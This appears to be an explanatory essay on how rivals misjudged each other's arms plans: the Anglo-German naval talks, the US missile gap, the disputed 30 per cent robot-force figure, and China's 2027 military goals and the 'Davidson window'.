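The two governments discussed their navies for almost three years from 1909. Woodward (1935) describes negotiations over shipbuilding programmes, fleet ratios and "political formulas", the wording of a wider agreement. An exchange of shipbuilding information was the least ambitious idea, since neither side would have had to give up a ship. *Pulling Away from the Precipice* (Seligmann, 2024) reports that Captain Hugh Watson, who succeeded Heath in August 1910, held out the prospect of such an exchange to all the senior German officers and officials he met.

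The German foreign secretary, Alfred von Kiderlen-Waechter, hoped to use a settlement to draw Britain away from the Entente, its understanding with France and Russia (Bolen, *Kiderlen's Policy in Anglo-German Naval Conversations, 1909-1912*, 1949). Britain wanted a smaller German fleet but would not promise neutrality in return. The war secretary, Richard Haldane, went to Berlin in February 1912 and came back without a deal. According to Mental Floss' *World War I Centennial*, Germany announced its last naval expansion on 22 March, after Britain had threatened to outbuild it by at least 60 per cent. Ten days later Winston Churchill, McKenna's successor, told Parliament that negotiations on exchanging information were still "in progress" (Hansard, *HC Deb 01 April 1912 vol 36 c851*, 1912), but they produced no agreement.

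Churchill then proposed that both countries pause building warships. The International Churchill Society (2015) reports that Germany's rulers, the British opposition and members of Churchill's own government opposed the idea.

Exchanging information could have corrected the 1909 mistake only if the British had believed what the Germans told them. Officials who had caught Tirpitz doing what he had always denied were unlikely to accept his figures without inspecting the yards. Fisher wrote to a royal secretary, "The fact is we must have a large margin against lying!" An official at the Foreign Office thought even honest declarations missed the point, because what mattered was how many ships the Germans could build if they needed to.

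### From bombers to missiles

The Soviet Union published no equivalent of the Navy Laws, and foreigners could not tour its factories. Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a collection published by the CIA, reprints an internal history of the resulting American estimates and a chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan.

The first alarm was about bombers. On 13 July 1955 American attachés watched an air display in Moscow and counted 28 Bisons, a new long-range bomber. Air force analysts assumed that the Soviet Union owned about twice as many as it had shown, that the factory ran two shifts and that a second factory would follow. In 1956 the official forecast, a National Intelligence Estimate, was that the Soviet Union would have up to 500 long-range bombers within four or five years. At one point the air force predicted 600 to 800 Bisons. CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* notes that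 analysts later blamed a Soviet deception at the display, but Kaplan writes that nobody has confirmed the theory that the same aircraft flew past twice.

Economists at the CIA found the mistake by reading the numbers on the bombers' tails. The numbers ended in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 or 30 to 34, but never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory was evidently making aircraft in batches of five, not ten as the air force had assumed. From July 1956 the U-2, an American spy plane, also provided evidence. Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, gives the revised figure as 125 advanced bombers instead of 700.

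According to Kaplan, air force intelligence then reused the number 500 for a different weapon, the ICBM. The Soviet Union had tested one in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October. In November the official estimate was that it would have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier if it rushed. Some officers at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American nuclear bombers, thought it might have 1,000. The United States planned to have 24 of its own ready by 1960 and 65 by 1961. The difference between the forecast Soviet force and the planned American one became known as the missile gap.

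Khrushchev encouraged the fear by announcing in February 1959, "We have organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles." He gave no total and offered no way to check the claim, but CIA analysts accepted the start of mass production as a fact in a paper that June. The boast gave analysts another reason to keep the forecast of 500, which was already more than a year old.

### Forecasts and launchers

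The test evidence did not fit such a large force. By August 1958 the CIA had counted six Soviet ICBM tests. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the American Atlas missile, pointed out that a missile needed at least 20 tests before an army could rely on it. He concluded that the CIA was missing tests. The CIA looked for more, found none and gradually came to believe that the forecast was wrong.

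A panel of outside experts reached a similar view in August 1959. It had expected 30 to 40 tests by then and learned of only 25, so it judged the Soviet pace to be "deliberate" rather than rushed. Later forecasts were lower, but the agencies disagreed about how much lower. The table compares their figures for Soviet ICBM launchers with the number the CIA later established.

| Date of estimate | Agency | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
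|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | Majority view | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| February 1960 | Air force | 185 | 385 | 640 |
| August 1960 | CIA | between 50 and 200 | – | 400 |
| August 1960 | Air force | about 200 | – | 700 |
| August 1960 | Army and navy | about 50 | – | 200 |
| June 1961 | Majority view | 50–100 | 100–200 | 150–300 |
| June 1961 | Air force | at least 120 | 300 | 550 |
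| June 1961 | Army and navy | "a few" | 50–100 | 100–200 |
| **Actual launchers** | | **4** | **38** | **91** |

In February 1960, the majority American estimate for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times the number of launchers the Soviet Union turned out to have. Britain's worst case in 1909 was roughly double the real German fleet. The comparison is imperfect, because battleships take years to build and the work is done in shipyards that people can see. Still, Germany's published schedule and known shipyards limited what British analysts could plausibly fear, while American analysts had to guess at both the Soviet plan and the factories.

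The February 1960 forecast was wrong mainly because the Soviet leadership had secretly decided to deploy its first ICBM at only one place and wait for better missiles. The missile, which the Americans called the SS-6, was too big and awkward to be a good weapon. It could not stay fueled for long, and each site needed huge support facilities. American analysts saw the SS-6 tests continue and took them as a sign that many more launchers would follow.

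### Air force budgets and the 1960 election

The American air force gave the highest estimates and had the most to gain from them, since a large Soviet missile force would justify a large American one. The army and navy competed with it for money, and from August 1960 they gave the lowest estimates. Kaplan writes that few people in the CIA or the air force took the low figures seriously, partly because the motive behind them seemed obvious, yet they were the closest to the truth. Knowing that every service had an interest in its own estimate did not help anyone work out which was right.

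Some air force officers also used the lack of evidence as an argument for more missiles. Strategic Air Command's intelligence staff gave briefings that claimed the Soviet Union had hidden ICBMs in barn silos and medieval monasteries. Analysts at RAND, a research institute that the air force funded, tried to be cautious by testing their conclusions against an attack by only 150 or 250 missiles. They did not know that other agencies had forecast as few as 50, and the real number was far lower still.

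Senator Stuart Symington, a former air force secretary who hoped to become president, took up the cause after Lanphier came to him. In August 1958 he told President Eisenhower that the intelligence agencies were misleading him. Eisenhower had asked an aide to find out what had happened to the bomber gap, and the answer made him doubt the missile gap. But he could not give Congress some of his best evidence, because it came from secret U-2 flights.

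In January 1960 the defence secretary, Thomas Gates, said that there was no gap, because the intelligence agencies were now estimating what the Soviet Union intended to build instead of what it could build. A year earlier, his predecessor had said that the Soviet Union could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. Many senators thought the new method looked like a trick to make the danger disappear, and they questioned the head of the CIA for most of a day. The American Prospect (1994) calls the gap "a critical election theme" for the Democrats that year, and their candidate, John F. Kennedy, narrowly won. RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021) says that the gap influenced the result, although many other issues could also have done so in such a close election.

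### How satellites closed the gap

To rule out a large missile force, the CIA had to show that almost every possible launch site was empty. The U-2 could not do this. Howard Stoertz, who worked on the estimates, said in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* (1986) that the aircraft could not search large areas of Soviet territory. The lack of reports of launchers therefore proved little. The flights ended on 1 May 1960, when the Soviet Union shot down a U-2.

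That August the American satellite programme Corona returned its first film. The single mission produced more usable pictures of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together, according to Bird and Bird. The pictures were blurrier than the U-2's but covered far more ground. Over the next year they showed that the suspected sites either had no missiles or were still at an early stage of construction. Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel who spied for the CIA and the British, reported in the spring of 1961 that Khrushchev was bluffing. On 21 September a new official estimate lowered the count of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. Four days later the columnist Joseph Alsop, who had done much to publicise the missile gap, printed the gist of the estimate.

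More than a year passed between the first satellite pictures and this estimate. In June 1961 the majority still believed that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 launchers, because the missing missiles could still be in places that nobody had photographed. The air force dissented again in September and predicted that the Soviet Union would deploy the SS-6 after all.

### What the two sides built

The United States put its first ICBMs into service in 1959 and was probably ahead of the Soviet Union from then on. In November 1961 the Kennedy administration set its planned ICBM force at 1,200, according to Weapons and Warfare. Carl Kaysen, a White House adviser, had asked whether this was too many, since the numbers might be based on an exaggerated estimate, and worried that they could encourage a Soviet build-up. His objections had little effect. The United States eventually deployed 1,054.

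The Soviet Union expanded more slowly at first. The U.S. State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* reproduces a later estimate that the Soviets had 105 to 120 working launchers in October 1963. By about 1970 they had more than a thousand and had overtaken the United States.

Historians and officials disagree about how much of the American build-up the scare caused. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968), a draft paper defending the agency, accepts that the agency's estimates contributed to the crisis but mainly blames real Soviet progress in missiles and spaceflight. Kaplan gives more weight to the air force, which wanted several thousand ICBMs and used the forecasts to justify them. The timing partly supports both accounts. After the Soviet successes of 1957, the United States started or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once, which looks like a response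 to fear. But the government settled on 1,200 missiles two months after its own analysts had cut their estimate of the Soviet force to 25 launchers at most. Fear of the existing Soviet force cannot explain that number, though programmes begun in the panic years had by then acquired contracts and supporters.

Kaysen's worry about provoking the Soviet Union is also hard to confirm for the early years. By late 1963 American analysts had found 18 Soviet ICBM complexes, with about 220 launchers finished or under construction. The Soviet Union had begun all 18 complexes before December 1961, too early for most of that work to be a response to the American decision that November. The complexes could have been a response to earlier American programmes, or Soviet leaders might have built them anyway. Penkovskiy had warned the CIA in spring 1961 that the missiles would come eventually, because millions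 of people were already working on them.

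## The 30 percent robot force attributed to both Russia and the United States

From about 2016, Western writers reported that Russia planned to make 30 per cent of its forces robotic by 2025 or 2030, while Russian writers reported the same plan, with the same dates, for the United States. The United States had set a similar goal in 2000, but by 2016 it had already missed it. The 30 per cent figure passed between the rivals through trade websites, news agencies and military journals, unlike the missile gap, which American officials produced largely by themselves in secret estimates.

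### One-third by 2010 and 2015

In May 2000 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2000), chaired by the Republican John Warner, finished its draft of the annual US defence authorisation bill. In it, the committee told the Pentagon to aim for one-third of operational deep-strike aircraft, which attack targets far behind the front, to be uncrewed within ten years, and one-third of ground combat vehicles within 15 years. The committee added $246.3 million for "remotely controlled" air and ground combat vehicles. Warner presented the initiative as a way to apply the lessons of the 1999 air campaign in Kosovo, and did not claim that a rival was ahead in robots.

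The Senate and the House agreed on a joint text in October. Section 220 of the resulting act made it "a goal of the Armed Forces" to reach both one-third shares with "unmanned, remotely controlled technology", the first by 2010 and the second by 2015. The extra money fell to $146.0 million, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Senate and House Complete Conference on National Defense Authorization Bill* (2000). That was less than 0.05 per cent of the $309.9 billion in the bill.

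In the same press release, the committee left out the shares and wrote only that the money would help field uncrewed air combat vehicles by 2010 and uncrewed ground combat vehicles by 2015. A reader who relied on the release could have thought that a few working machines would meet the goal.

The Pentagon's best hope for the aircraft was the Joint Unmanned Combat Air Systems programme, which was developing two families of experimental jets until the department ended it in 2006. The navy continued part of the work and landed one of the jets, the X-47B, on an aircraft carrier in 2013, but never put the type into service. For the ground vehicles, the army relied on Future Combat Systems, a plan for crewed and uncrewed vehicles that would share one network. Robert Gates, then defence secretary, cancelled the crewed vehicles in 2009 and broke up the programme. The army dropped its last armed robot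 in 2011.

At the 2010 deadline, the United States had thousands of drones, but none in service was designed for deep strike. In January 2012 the Congressional Research Service counted about 7,500 drones and about 10,800 crewed aircraft, which put drones at 41 per cent of the total, well above Warner's third. But some 5,300 of the drones were Ravens, small hand-launched scouts, and without them the share falls to about 17 per cent. Only about 160 were Predators and Reapers, the large drones known for firing missiles, and counting them alone gives a share of about 1.5 per cent.

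Even the Predators and Reapers were slow, propeller-driven aircraft that would have had little chance against modern air defences. They struck targets in places where nobody could easily shoot them down, which was not the mission Congress had described.

The ground goal was missed just as clearly. By 2015 the army had bought thousands of small tracked robots, mainly to find and disarm roadside bombs, but it had no uncrewed combat vehicle in service. Missing the shares did not violate the law, which had set them only as a goal.

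### The Russian programme of 2014

Russia started from a weak position. In its 2008 war with Georgia it had one Soviet-era drone system, while Georgia had 40 Israeli drones, according to Re: Russia's *The Fight Against the Human Factor* (2023), a summary of research by RAND. The Russian defence ministry spent 5 billion roubles on drones of its own, found they did not meet its standards and bought Israeli ones in 2009.

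In December 2014 Pavel Popov, a deputy defence minister, told the military newspaper Krasnaya Zvezda that the ministry had approved a programme to create advanced military robots by 2025. He said robots were needed because of soldiers' safety, the length of Russia's border and the dangers of working in places such as the Arctic, according to *Russia Approves Program to Develop Military Robots* (2014) by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Sergei Popov, who ran the ministry's robotics research centre, later described the same programme in an interview that Military Review published in English as *Artificial intelligence recruits young scientists*. He dated its approval to October 2014 and said that since 2011 the armed forces had increased their drones ninefold, their naval robots fourfold and their ground robots threefold, but he didn't say how many they had started with. Neither man gave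 a target share of robots in these accounts.

Outsiders cannot look up the programme's targets because the document is classified. Samuel Bendett, an American specialist in Russian military robotics, explained this at an event at CNAS, a Washington think tank (*Transcript from Russian Advances in Military Automation and AI*, 2020).

Russian specialists criticized the plans at the time. In *Военная робототехника* ("Military Robotics"), Khripunov, Chirov and Blagodaryashchev (2015) complained that the ministry's documents were mostly conceptual and fragmentary, and did not justify with numbers what robots were for or how much they would contribute. They added that many of the technical requirements rested on expert opinion, which could reflect the interests of a particular department, and that specialists had not agreed on terms. The research they listed as still to be done included a method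 for working out how many robots the armed forces needed.

Sergei Popov called the same task urgent. If the ministry did adopt a 30 per cent target in these years, it probably chose the number before anyone could calculate whether it was right. This would not have been unusual, since Warner's committee had also chosen a simple fraction.

### The earliest trace of the 30 per cent

The earliest traceable version of the Russian claim is in English, on the defence trade website Defense Update. The site wrote that "about 30 percent of the Russian combat power" would consist of remotely controlled and robotic platforms ten years later. It called this the goal of a research programme that the "Russian Military Industrial Committee" had approved. The committee was presumably the Military-Industrial Commission, through which Russian leaders oversee the arms industry. Defense Update did not name a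 document or an official, or say when the programme was approved.

The text was online by 4 January 2016, when a blogger copied its opening into The Dragon's Tales' *Russia Aims to Have 30% of its Combat Power to be Robotic* (2016). Three days later, Sputnik's *Universal Soldiers* (2016) repeated the claim in almost the same words. It placed the claim directly after a quotation from Pavel Popov, the deputy minister, about robots that the army would receive that year, so a hurried reader could have thought that he had announced the 30 per cent too.

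Because the wording is so similar, Sputnik's article is not independent confirmation. The agency may have copied the trade website, or both may have used an earlier text. If Sputnik copied the website, later writers could cite a foreign website's unsourced sentence as a Russian statement, because a Russian state agency had published it.

No Russian-language original has turned up, though one may well exist, since a Russian newspaper or official could have given the figure in 2015 without any foreign archive keeping a copy. The best Russian evidence dates from more than a year after the Defense Update article. In March 2017 the defence ministry held a conference outside Moscow on robots. Sputnik's *Metal Warriors* (2017), drawing on the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, reported that the armed forces were carrying out a "concept" for robotic systems that ran until 2025. Under it, robots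 would reach 30 per cent of "the overall structure of Russian military equipment" within eight years.

This is better evidence than the trade website because it links the figure to a named type of document and an official event. It is still second-hand, since the article quotes Alexander Mironov, a senior ministry official, on the conference's purpose but not on the 30 per cent. Russian planners probably did discuss such a share, but whether the Military-Industrial Commission ever approved it remains unproven.

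### How the wording changed

The wording changed from "combat power" in the first article to "military equipment" in the second. Anyone with access to the records can count equipment, although they would still have to decide whether a hand-launched drone counts as much as a tank. Combat power has no agreed unit, so a planner could raise the robotic share of it either by buying robots or by assigning each robot a higher value.

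Other writers changed the date and the technology. In 2017 Greg Allen and Taniel Chan, writing for Harvard's Belfer Center, put the deadline at 2030 and described the platforms as remote-controlled and "autonomous". Some later accounts in English called them "AI-enabled". In a briefing for the European Parliament, Clapp returned to the 2025 date but wrote of "automating" equipment.

Both dates may come from Russian documents. Khripunov and his colleagues mention a concept for using military robots up to 2030 and a separate programme that ran to 2025 with a forecast to 2030. A foreign writer who knew of only one of these documents, or confused the two, could have chosen either year.

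The change from "robotic" to "AI-enabled" is harder to justify. The machines in the early reports were mostly operated by people. The Uran-6, which clears mines, had an operator up to about a kilometre away, and the Vikhr, a 14.7-tonne armed vehicle based on an infantry carrier, was also remote-controlled. Nadibaidze (2022) explains in *Russian Perceptions of Military AI, Automation, and Autonomy* that Russian military writers use several overlapping words, including "automation", "robotization" and "intellectualization", for the same general process. Russia was better at remote control and automation than at machine learning, so a translator who wrote "AI-enabled" credited it with a plan based on its weaker technology.

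The loose vocabulary also made the target easier to meet on paper. Russian documents used terms such as "robotic systems" and "artificial intelligence" for equipment that merely automated a task people had done by hand. Re: Russia reports that the RAND researchers thought Russia could reach 30 per cent by 2025 only by counting such equipment. Russian researchers said that robots broke down often, worked less well than systems with human operators and cost too much to buy in large numbers.

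A mistranslation made the goal look like an accomplished fact. UNDEF, an Argentine defence university, published the Defense Update text on its website as *Las FFAA Rusas realizan ensayos operacionales a sus "Robots de Combate"*, with a Spanish introduction directly above the original English. The introduction translated "ten years from now" as "en los últimos 10 años" ("in the last ten years"), so robots appeared to make up nearly a third of Russia's combat power already.

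### The same claim about the United States

In 2016 the Russian specialist Sergei Makarenko published a survey of military robots in a Russian journal on control and communication systems. *The Rise of Russia's Military Robots* (Allik, Fahey and colleagues, 2021), a study for the Estonian institute ICDS, quotes his claim that the US armed forces expected robots to be "30 percent of the total composition of combat vehicles by 2030". Makarenko added that this would make the units with robots 2 to 2.5 times as capable.

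Section 220 is the obvious candidate for the source of this claim. Both concerned combat vehicles, and Section 220's goal of one-third is close to 30 per cent. Its deadline had passed in 2015, the year before Makarenko's article, so Makarenko might have assumed that the Americans had postponed the goal. But the resemblance is the only evidence for this explanation. Makarenko could have relied on an American forecast or a magazine article, and 30 per cent is a common enough number for two authors to reach it separately.

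Another version appeared in 2019 in the Military-Industrial Courier, a Russian defence weekly. According to a summary by the Russian state news agency TASS that Army Recognition published, the article said robots would make up 30 per cent of American ground forces by 2025. It also said the United States planned for uncrewed vehicles to make up 45 per cent of its "air attack means" by the same year. The summary cites no American document for either figure.

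At least one of the article's other claims had a real source, which the article exaggerated. The Russian weekly reported that American experts expected robots to help cut a brigade from 4,000 soldiers to 3,000. In January 2014 General Robert Cone, who was in charge of the US Army's training and doctrine, had said that he was considering a cut of this size and wanted to study whether robots could take over some of the work.

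| Claim | Whose force | Robotic share | Share of what | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US law, 2000 | United States | one-third | deep-strike aircraft | 2010 |
| US law, 2000 | United States | one-third | ground combat vehicles | 2015 |
| Defense Update, by January 2016 | Russia | about 30% | combat power | "ten years from now" |
| Makarenko, 2016 | United States | 30% | combat vehicles | 2030 |
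| Sputnik, March 2017 | Russia | 30% | military equipment | 2025 |
| Army Recognition, 2019 | United States | 30% | ground forces | 2025 |
| Army Recognition, 2019 | United States | 45% | air attack means | 2025 |

### Did the figures influence anyone?

The Russian articles show that people who wanted to argue for military robots could cite the figure. Nadibaidze quotes a September 2019 article from the same weekly, by Aleksey Bytyev and Lyudmila Smirnova, as an example of the Russian argument for concentrating on a few important technologies. The quoted words are so close to a passage in the TASS summary that both almost certainly come from the same article. The article argued that Russia spent much less than its opponents and would fall further behind if it tried to catch up in everything. It recommended that Russia look for cheap ways to counter new American weapons, invest in AI and develop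 the weapons in which it was already strong, including strategic ones.

This differs from Richardson's model, in which one side's arms simply raise the other's. The weekly said that the United States was building a largely robotic force, but advised Russia to respond partly with other kinds of weapon. It also questioned how well the American programme was going, saying that the United States had just over 2,000 people who could operate combat drones and needed at least another 15,000, and that it was "in a dead end for the moment".

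Allik and his colleagues go further and conclude that Russia's development of robots was driven by the perception that other leading armies were pursuing them and that Russia had to catch up. Makarenko's sentence is a fair example of that perception, but a journal article cannot show what Russian ministers believed, let alone why they spent money.

Nadibaidze mentions several other motives, including Russia's long border, falling number of military personnel, tight budgets and wish to be recognised as a great power. She quotes Vadim Kozyulin, of the Russian think tank PIR Center, who called combat robots a promising export and a signal that Russia was ready to challenge American leadership in technology. If that was the purpose, Russian officials had little reason to correct foreigners who exaggerated the programme.

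Some Western analysts did not expect Russia to meet the 30 per cent target but still recommended action against the programme. Marcinek and Han (2023), in *Russia's Asymmetric Response to 21st Century Strategic Competition*, the RAND study behind Re: Russia's summary, judged that Russia still lagged behind the United States, Israel and China. They proposed enforcing export controls more tightly and adopting immigration policies that would make it easier for Russian specialists to leave. Russia could still build some dangerous robots even if it fell far short of 30 per cent.

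### What Russia had by 2025

Russia made progress with drones before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Bendett said it had over 2,000 by 2020, up from fewer than 200 in 2012 and 2013. In Syria, its drones found targets, guided airstrikes and helped gunners correct their aim, and they flew more missions than its crewed aircraft. The first armed drones entered Russian service only in late 2020, according to Marcinek and Han.

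The war then raised the numbers far above those in the earlier reports, and in autumn 2025 Russia made uncrewed systems a separate branch of its forces, according to the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Russia is adapting its armed forces for unmanned warfare*. Sputnik (2025) reported President Vladimir Putin as saying that the troops had received more than 1.5 million drones, over 4,000 armoured weapons and 180 combat aircraft and helicopters in 2024. He added that the troops still did not have enough first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers using the camera feed.

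Drones made up more than 99 per cent of the items on that list, but this figure does not show how much of Russia's military power was robotic. It counts each drone the same as a tank or a fighter jet, although most of the drones were presumably small and cheap, and many would last for a single flight. The list also covers only one year's deliveries and leaves out the older tanks, guns and aircraft that the army already had.

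Ground vehicles give a very different result. Defence minister Andrei Belousov said that industry and volunteer organisations had supplied "several hundred" ground robots in 2024, according to TASS's *Russia to step up number of ground-based robots in army* (2025). If the true figure was 500, robots made up about 11 per cent of that year's combined total of robots and armoured weapons. With 4,000 armoured weapons, Russia would have needed about 1,700 robots to reach 30 per cent. This comparison overstates the robots' share, because some of them carried supplies or cleared mines and would not count as combat vehicles.

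The share is smaller still if it refers to work done. According to Defence Blog's *New report tracks Russia’s growing combat ground robot fleet* (2026), ground robots carried about 0.2 per cent of Russian military supplies.

| What the total consists of | Share that is uncrewed or involves uncrewed systems |
|---|---|
| Drones, armoured weapons and aircraft delivered in 2024, by number | over 99% |
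| Fire missions in Ukraine, according to Belousov | up to 80% |
| Ground robots and armoured weapons delivered in 2024, assuming 500 robots | about 11% |
| Military supplies moved, by volume | about 0.2% |

Russia could therefore claim to have far exceeded a 30 per cent target while a critic claimed it had barely started, and neither could prove the other wrong without a published definition of the total. The American count of 2012 had the same weakness, because the share of drones ranged from 1.5 to 41 per cent depending on which drones an analyst included. Rounding matters far less, since "30 per cent" and "one-third" differ by about three percentage points, while a change in the denominator can move the result by more than ninety.

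An outsider could also have detected the failure of the American target more easily than that of the Russian one. Congress had named two fleets that foreign analysts could watch, and by 2010 they could see that no uncrewed deep-strike aircraft was entering service. The Russian target referred only to "combat power", which didn't specify anything they could look for.

### Up to 80 per cent of fire missions

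In September 2025, Belousov said that up to 80 per cent of fire missions in the war zone involved uncrewed systems (China Daily, 2025). Anyone who remembered the earlier 30 per cent target could have concluded that Russia had more than doubled it.

But a fire mission is an event, such as an attack on a trench or a vehicle, whereas the 30 per cent target concerned what the armed forces owned or how powerful they were. One drone can take part in many missions. Suppose a unit has ten guns and one drone, which watches every target and tells the gunners where their shells are landing. All of the unit's fire missions involve an uncrewed system, but only one of its 11 pieces of equipment, or 9 per cent, is uncrewed. On Belousov's measure it would score 100 per cent, the same as a unit that has only attack drones, which fly into their targets.

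The figure also covers only the war in Ukraine, not Russia's forces elsewhere, such as its navy at sea or its nuclear missile units, and it does not measure autonomy. Like Britain's "up to 24" drones, it is a maximum, which might describe a particular sector or a good week.

Belousov used the figure while chairing a technical council on the control of uncrewed systems. He was arguing that success in the war depended largely on how effectively people controlled these systems, not reporting on the 2014 programme.

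## China's 2027, 2035 and 2049 military goals and how Washington read them

China has set goals for modernising its armed forces by 2027, 2035 and 2049, but it publishes almost no quantities with them, and none for drones, robots or AI users. American officials had to work out what China would have by each date. Many came to treat 2027 as the year by which it might invade Taiwan, the self-governing island it claims.

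### Three dates and few details

In 2017 Chinese leader Xi Jinping told a Communist Party congress that the country's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), should basically complete their modernisation by 2035 and become a "world-class" force by mid-century. Foreign writers usually give the second date as 2049, the centenary of the People's Republic.

The Chinese Communist Party added 2027 to its military goals after a closed meeting of its Central Committee in October 2020. CSIS's *Conflating Chinese Military Modernization Goals with a Timeline for Compelling Taiwan*, a 2021 commentary from a Washington think tank, quotes the announcement as calling for "ensuring the achievement of the 2027 centennial military building goal". The announcement gave almost no other detail. In March 2021 Xi said that the older goals still stood and that 2027 was an additional step, according to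 the Jamestown Foundation's *The Three Pillars Underpinning the 2027 Centennial Military Building Goal*.

| Date | What the PLA is to achieve | First announced | Anniversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | the "centennial military building goal" | 2020 | 100 years of the PLA |
| 2035 | modernisation "basically" complete | 2017 | none |
| Mid-century (2049) | a "world-class" force | 2017 | 100 years of the People's Republic |

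CSIS takes "world-class" to mean equal to the US military, but the phrase does not refer to any rival. None of the goals comes with a definition, a total, a starting point, a separate budget or a promise to publish results, so outsiders have nothing to measure progress against. Chinese officials can declare a goal met whenever they like. Xi had wanted the PLA to achieve basic mechanisation by 2020, and in November of that year a defence ministry spokesman announced that it had.

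The goals include "intelligentization", the Chinese military's term for building AI into weapons, command and operations. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024), a CSET study, describes it as the last of three overlapping phases, after mechanisation and "informatization", the use of information technology for command, precision strikes and cyber operations. When the party released more detail about the 2027 goal, it called for faster development of all three. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, formerly of the Central Military Commission, the body through which the party runs the PLA, has called intelligentization a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors. But the PLA has published no official guidance on how it would fight an intelligentized war, and Bresnick thinks it keeps the term vague on purpose.

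### What the 2026–2030 plan added

China's legislature adopted the 15th Five-Year Plan in March 2026. *Can the 15th Five-Year Plan Fix the People's Liberation Army's Procurement Bottlenecks?* (Liao and Arostegui, 2026) notes that the plan, which runs to 2030, is the last major planning cycle before the 2035 goal falls due. *China's new five-year plan reinforces PLA shift to 'intelligentised' warfare* (Nishanth P) lists AI, autonomous systems and networks to connect them among the plan's military priorities.

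The defence chapters of China's five-year plans usually repeat one another, so analysts look for new phrases. Tang's *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power* compares the new plan with the two earlier ones under Xi. The new plan is the first of the three to mention unmanned and intelligent warfare, the development of data resources, and an "intelligentized military system". The government also promised better "green channels", faster routes for bringing advanced civilian technology into the military. None of these items includes a figure.

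Tang reads the repeated phrases as a sign of failure. The previous plan told the PLA to speed up the modernisation of its military theory, and the new one sets up a programme for the same purpose, which suggests that the leadership was dissatisfied with progress. This is plausible, but governments also repeat themselves for continuity, and Tang accepts that some of the overlap reflects stable priorities. A set of new regulations is stronger evidence that Xi wants faster results. One of them, in force since March 2026, sets standards for judging whether work on military theory contributes to combat effectiveness.

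On 30 July 2026 Xi led a study session on military modernisation for the Politburo, the party's top leadership group. According to *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026), an English report by the state news agency Xinhua, he urged the PLA to fulfil its 2027 goals and make "decisive progress" towards basic modernisation. He also called for more military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" to "gradually establish an intelligent military system". In the Chinese text, carried by China Today, Xi tied the decisive progress to the new plan period, which ends in 2030. An analyst could treat 2030 as an additional checkpoint but would still not know which measures of progress to use.

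### Civilian targets of 70 and 90 per cent

The percentage targets that China's government publishes for AI adoption are civilian. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued guidelines for an initiative called "AI Plus". They called for the adoption rate of new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. An AI agent is software that can carry out a task in several steps with little supervision. The guidelines list six areas for the initiative, none of which is defence: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation.

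Unlike the military goals, these targets have numbers, but their denominator is unclear. Seventy per cent could refer to people, companies or devices. Someone who uses an AI assistant on a new phone might count towards the target, but that would not show whether an army brigade could rely on AI while an enemy was jamming its radios.

Neither the civilian nor the military goal for 2027 calls for a military that is 70 per cent AI-enabled, though a careless reader could combine the two because they share a year. Widespread civilian use of AI could still help the PLA indirectly by giving it more engineers and suppliers, but only if civilian companies can sell to it, which Tang says they have often found difficult.

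### The Davidson window

On 9 March 2021 Admiral Philip Davidson, who commanded American forces in the Indo-Pacific, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that China had long wanted to supplant American leadership by 2050 and that he worried it was moving this target closer. He said Taiwan was one of China's ambitions before then, and he thought the threat was "manifest during this decade, in fact, in the next six years" (quoted in Altman, 2026, *'Davidson Window' Admiral Hopes He Was Wrong*).

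Six years from 2021 was 2027, the year of the goal that the party had announced a few months earlier, though Davidson did not name the year. The period became known as the "Davidson window".

The spending most often linked to the warning is the Pacific Deterrence Initiative, which funds bases, missiles, exercises and supplies in the region. Congress authorised about $2.2 billion for it in fiscal 2021 and about $7.1 billion in fiscal 2022, the first budget after Davidson spoke. His testimony doesn't clearly explain the increase, because the initiative was already under way. The law that created it took effect on 1 January 2021, more than two months before the hearing. Davidson's command had asked Congress for about $20 billion over six years in spring 2020, before the party announced its 2027 goal.

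The initiative is also a label for money in the Pentagon's ordinary accounts, not a separate fund, and the Pentagon and Congress disagreed over which items should carry it. Some of the growth could therefore have come from relabelling, as with the Pentagon's drone request of 2026. The testimony probably made the spending easier to defend, but it cannot explain why the initiative existed.

The 2027 date has lasted longer in American planning than in most Chinese writing about Taiwan. General Ronald Clark, the commander of US Army Pacific, was Davidson's chief of staff in 2021 and helped prepare the testimony. Asked at a Honolulu conference in October 2026 whether the window was still relevant, he said it was for his command, as a deadline for being ready and not as a forecast of war (*Could China Invade Taiwan In 2027?* (2026)). His command has been rotating troops, equipment and supplies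 into the region to meet that deadline. The Taiwanese site Newtalk reported that Clark also called the six-year period an important benchmark for American budgets and strategy in the Pacific. He thought the most urgent problem was balancing sophisticated weapons against cheap ones that could be mass-produced, especially autonomous systems.

Clark can reasonably prepare for an attack he does not predict, and a government can likewise act on a target it doubts. But American forces must now be ready by a date that China set for its own forces. Chinese planners could reasonably see the American deadline as a reason to keep theirs.

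Other American commanders avoid the date. Admiral Sam Paparo, who now holds Davidson's old post, said on 5 December 2026 that he had always been careful not to treat 2027 as "a sell by or a go by date", because his forces had to be ready every day (Altman (2026), in *China's Confidence It Can Take Taiwan Is Growing*). He still saw a danger and warned that China was growing more confident that it could take Taiwan.

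Davidson said in November 2026 that he hoped he had been wrong. He argued that this would mean the steps taken by the United States and other governments had worked. But peace would also be consistent with China never having intended to attack in those years, so it could not show which explanation was right. Davidson has since joined the board of AV, a defence contractor that makes drones, but he was still in uniform when he gave the testimony.

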